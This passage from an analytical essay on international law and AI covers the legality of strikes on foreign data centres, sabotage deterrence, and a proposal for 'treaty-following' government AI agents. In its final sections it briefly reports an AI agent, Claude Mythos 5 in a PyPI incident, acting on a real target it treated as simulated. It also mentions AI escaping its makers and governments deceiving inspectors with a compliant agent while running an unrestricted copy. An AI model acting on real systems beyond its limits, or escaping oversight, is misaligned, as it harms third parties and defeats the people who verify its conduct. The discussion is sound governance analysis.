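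A state that bombed another state's data centre to stop a training run would have a weak claim to self-defence. The bombing would be a use of force under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. Article 51 permits self-defence against an armed attack, and training a model is not one. Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an imminent attack, if the need to act leaves "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". American diplomats developed that test after British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in 1837. A training run that lasts for months leaves time to deliberate. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a future threat, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter.

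Supporters of such strikes can argue that superintelligence is different because nobody could defend against it once it existed. But if fear of a future technology were enough, almost any state could justify attacking a rival's laboratory. The danger may also come from an AI that escapes its makers, which would not clearly be an attack by their state. The legal case for a strike would be much stronger if a government had finished the system and was about to use it against another country.

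The draft cites the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, as precedents. They show that states sometimes carry out such attacks, but not that the attacks are lawful. The draft's more promising idea is consent, since its parties would agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression. A state may consent to foreign force on its territory, but it is doubtful that consent given years earlier would still count if the government objected at the time of the attack. The treaty also could not remove the rights of states that never joined, although the draft authorises action against them too.

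Even in a lawful war, some strikes would be illegal. Under the draft, states would limit civilian harm "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", but the rule of proportionality in international humanitarian law has no exception for mission requirements. If a data centre also ran hospital systems, the attacker would have to take the expected harm to patients into account.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) suggests that the threat of sabotage could deter states from dangerous AI projects without any treaty, because each power would expect its rivals to disable such a project, first through cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing. But Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits threats of force as well as its use, and the ICJ said in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful if using it would be. A cyber operation that physically destroyed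 thousands of chips would almost certainly count as force. One that only slowed a project might not, though it could still violate sovereignty.

The policy of threatening sabotage could also make war more likely. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome when the United States and China face each other once, and that the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes a war game about such attacks and warns of catastrophic escalation. Threats of sabotage would worsen the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because a register of data centres would give attackers a list of targets.

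### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building treaty compliance into the AI agents that governments use. Such an agent would obey its officials except when an instruction would violate a designated treaty. Suppose a treaty forbids AI attacks on power grids and an intelligence officer asks an agent how a rival's grid works. The agent would check its planned steps against the treaty, read the published engineering reports and refuse to break into the control room. The state, not the agent, would still have the legal duties, and under the proposal the agent's conduct would be treated as the state's own.

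Limits could appeal more to states if AI agents reliably refused forbidden tasks. A rival might then only need to know that the agent's refusals were reliable, which would reveal fewer secrets than letting the rival watch everything the agent did.

The proposal depends on developers being able to build a treaty-following agent. Such an agent could accept the rule but treat a real target as simulated, as Claude Mythos 5 did in the PyPI incident. Officials could also deceive it, for example by telling it that a real control room was a replica.

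The agent would also have to interpret the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention, it should give the words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. This is manageable for a limit on the number of operations, but much harder for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". If each state trained its agents on its own reading, both could claim full compliance while doing what the other considered a breach. The article suggests that a treaty could include special rules of interpretation and a body to settle disputes. That body could rule on test cases in advance, and inspectors could check whether both states' agents followed its rulings.

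Inspectors would need to know which software a government was running, because it could show them an AI agent that refused forbidden tasks and use an unrestricted copy elsewhere. Agents designed to follow treaties would therefore be most useful for preventing accidents and restraining overzealous officials in a state that wanted to comply. A government determined to cheat could use other software or give the job to people.
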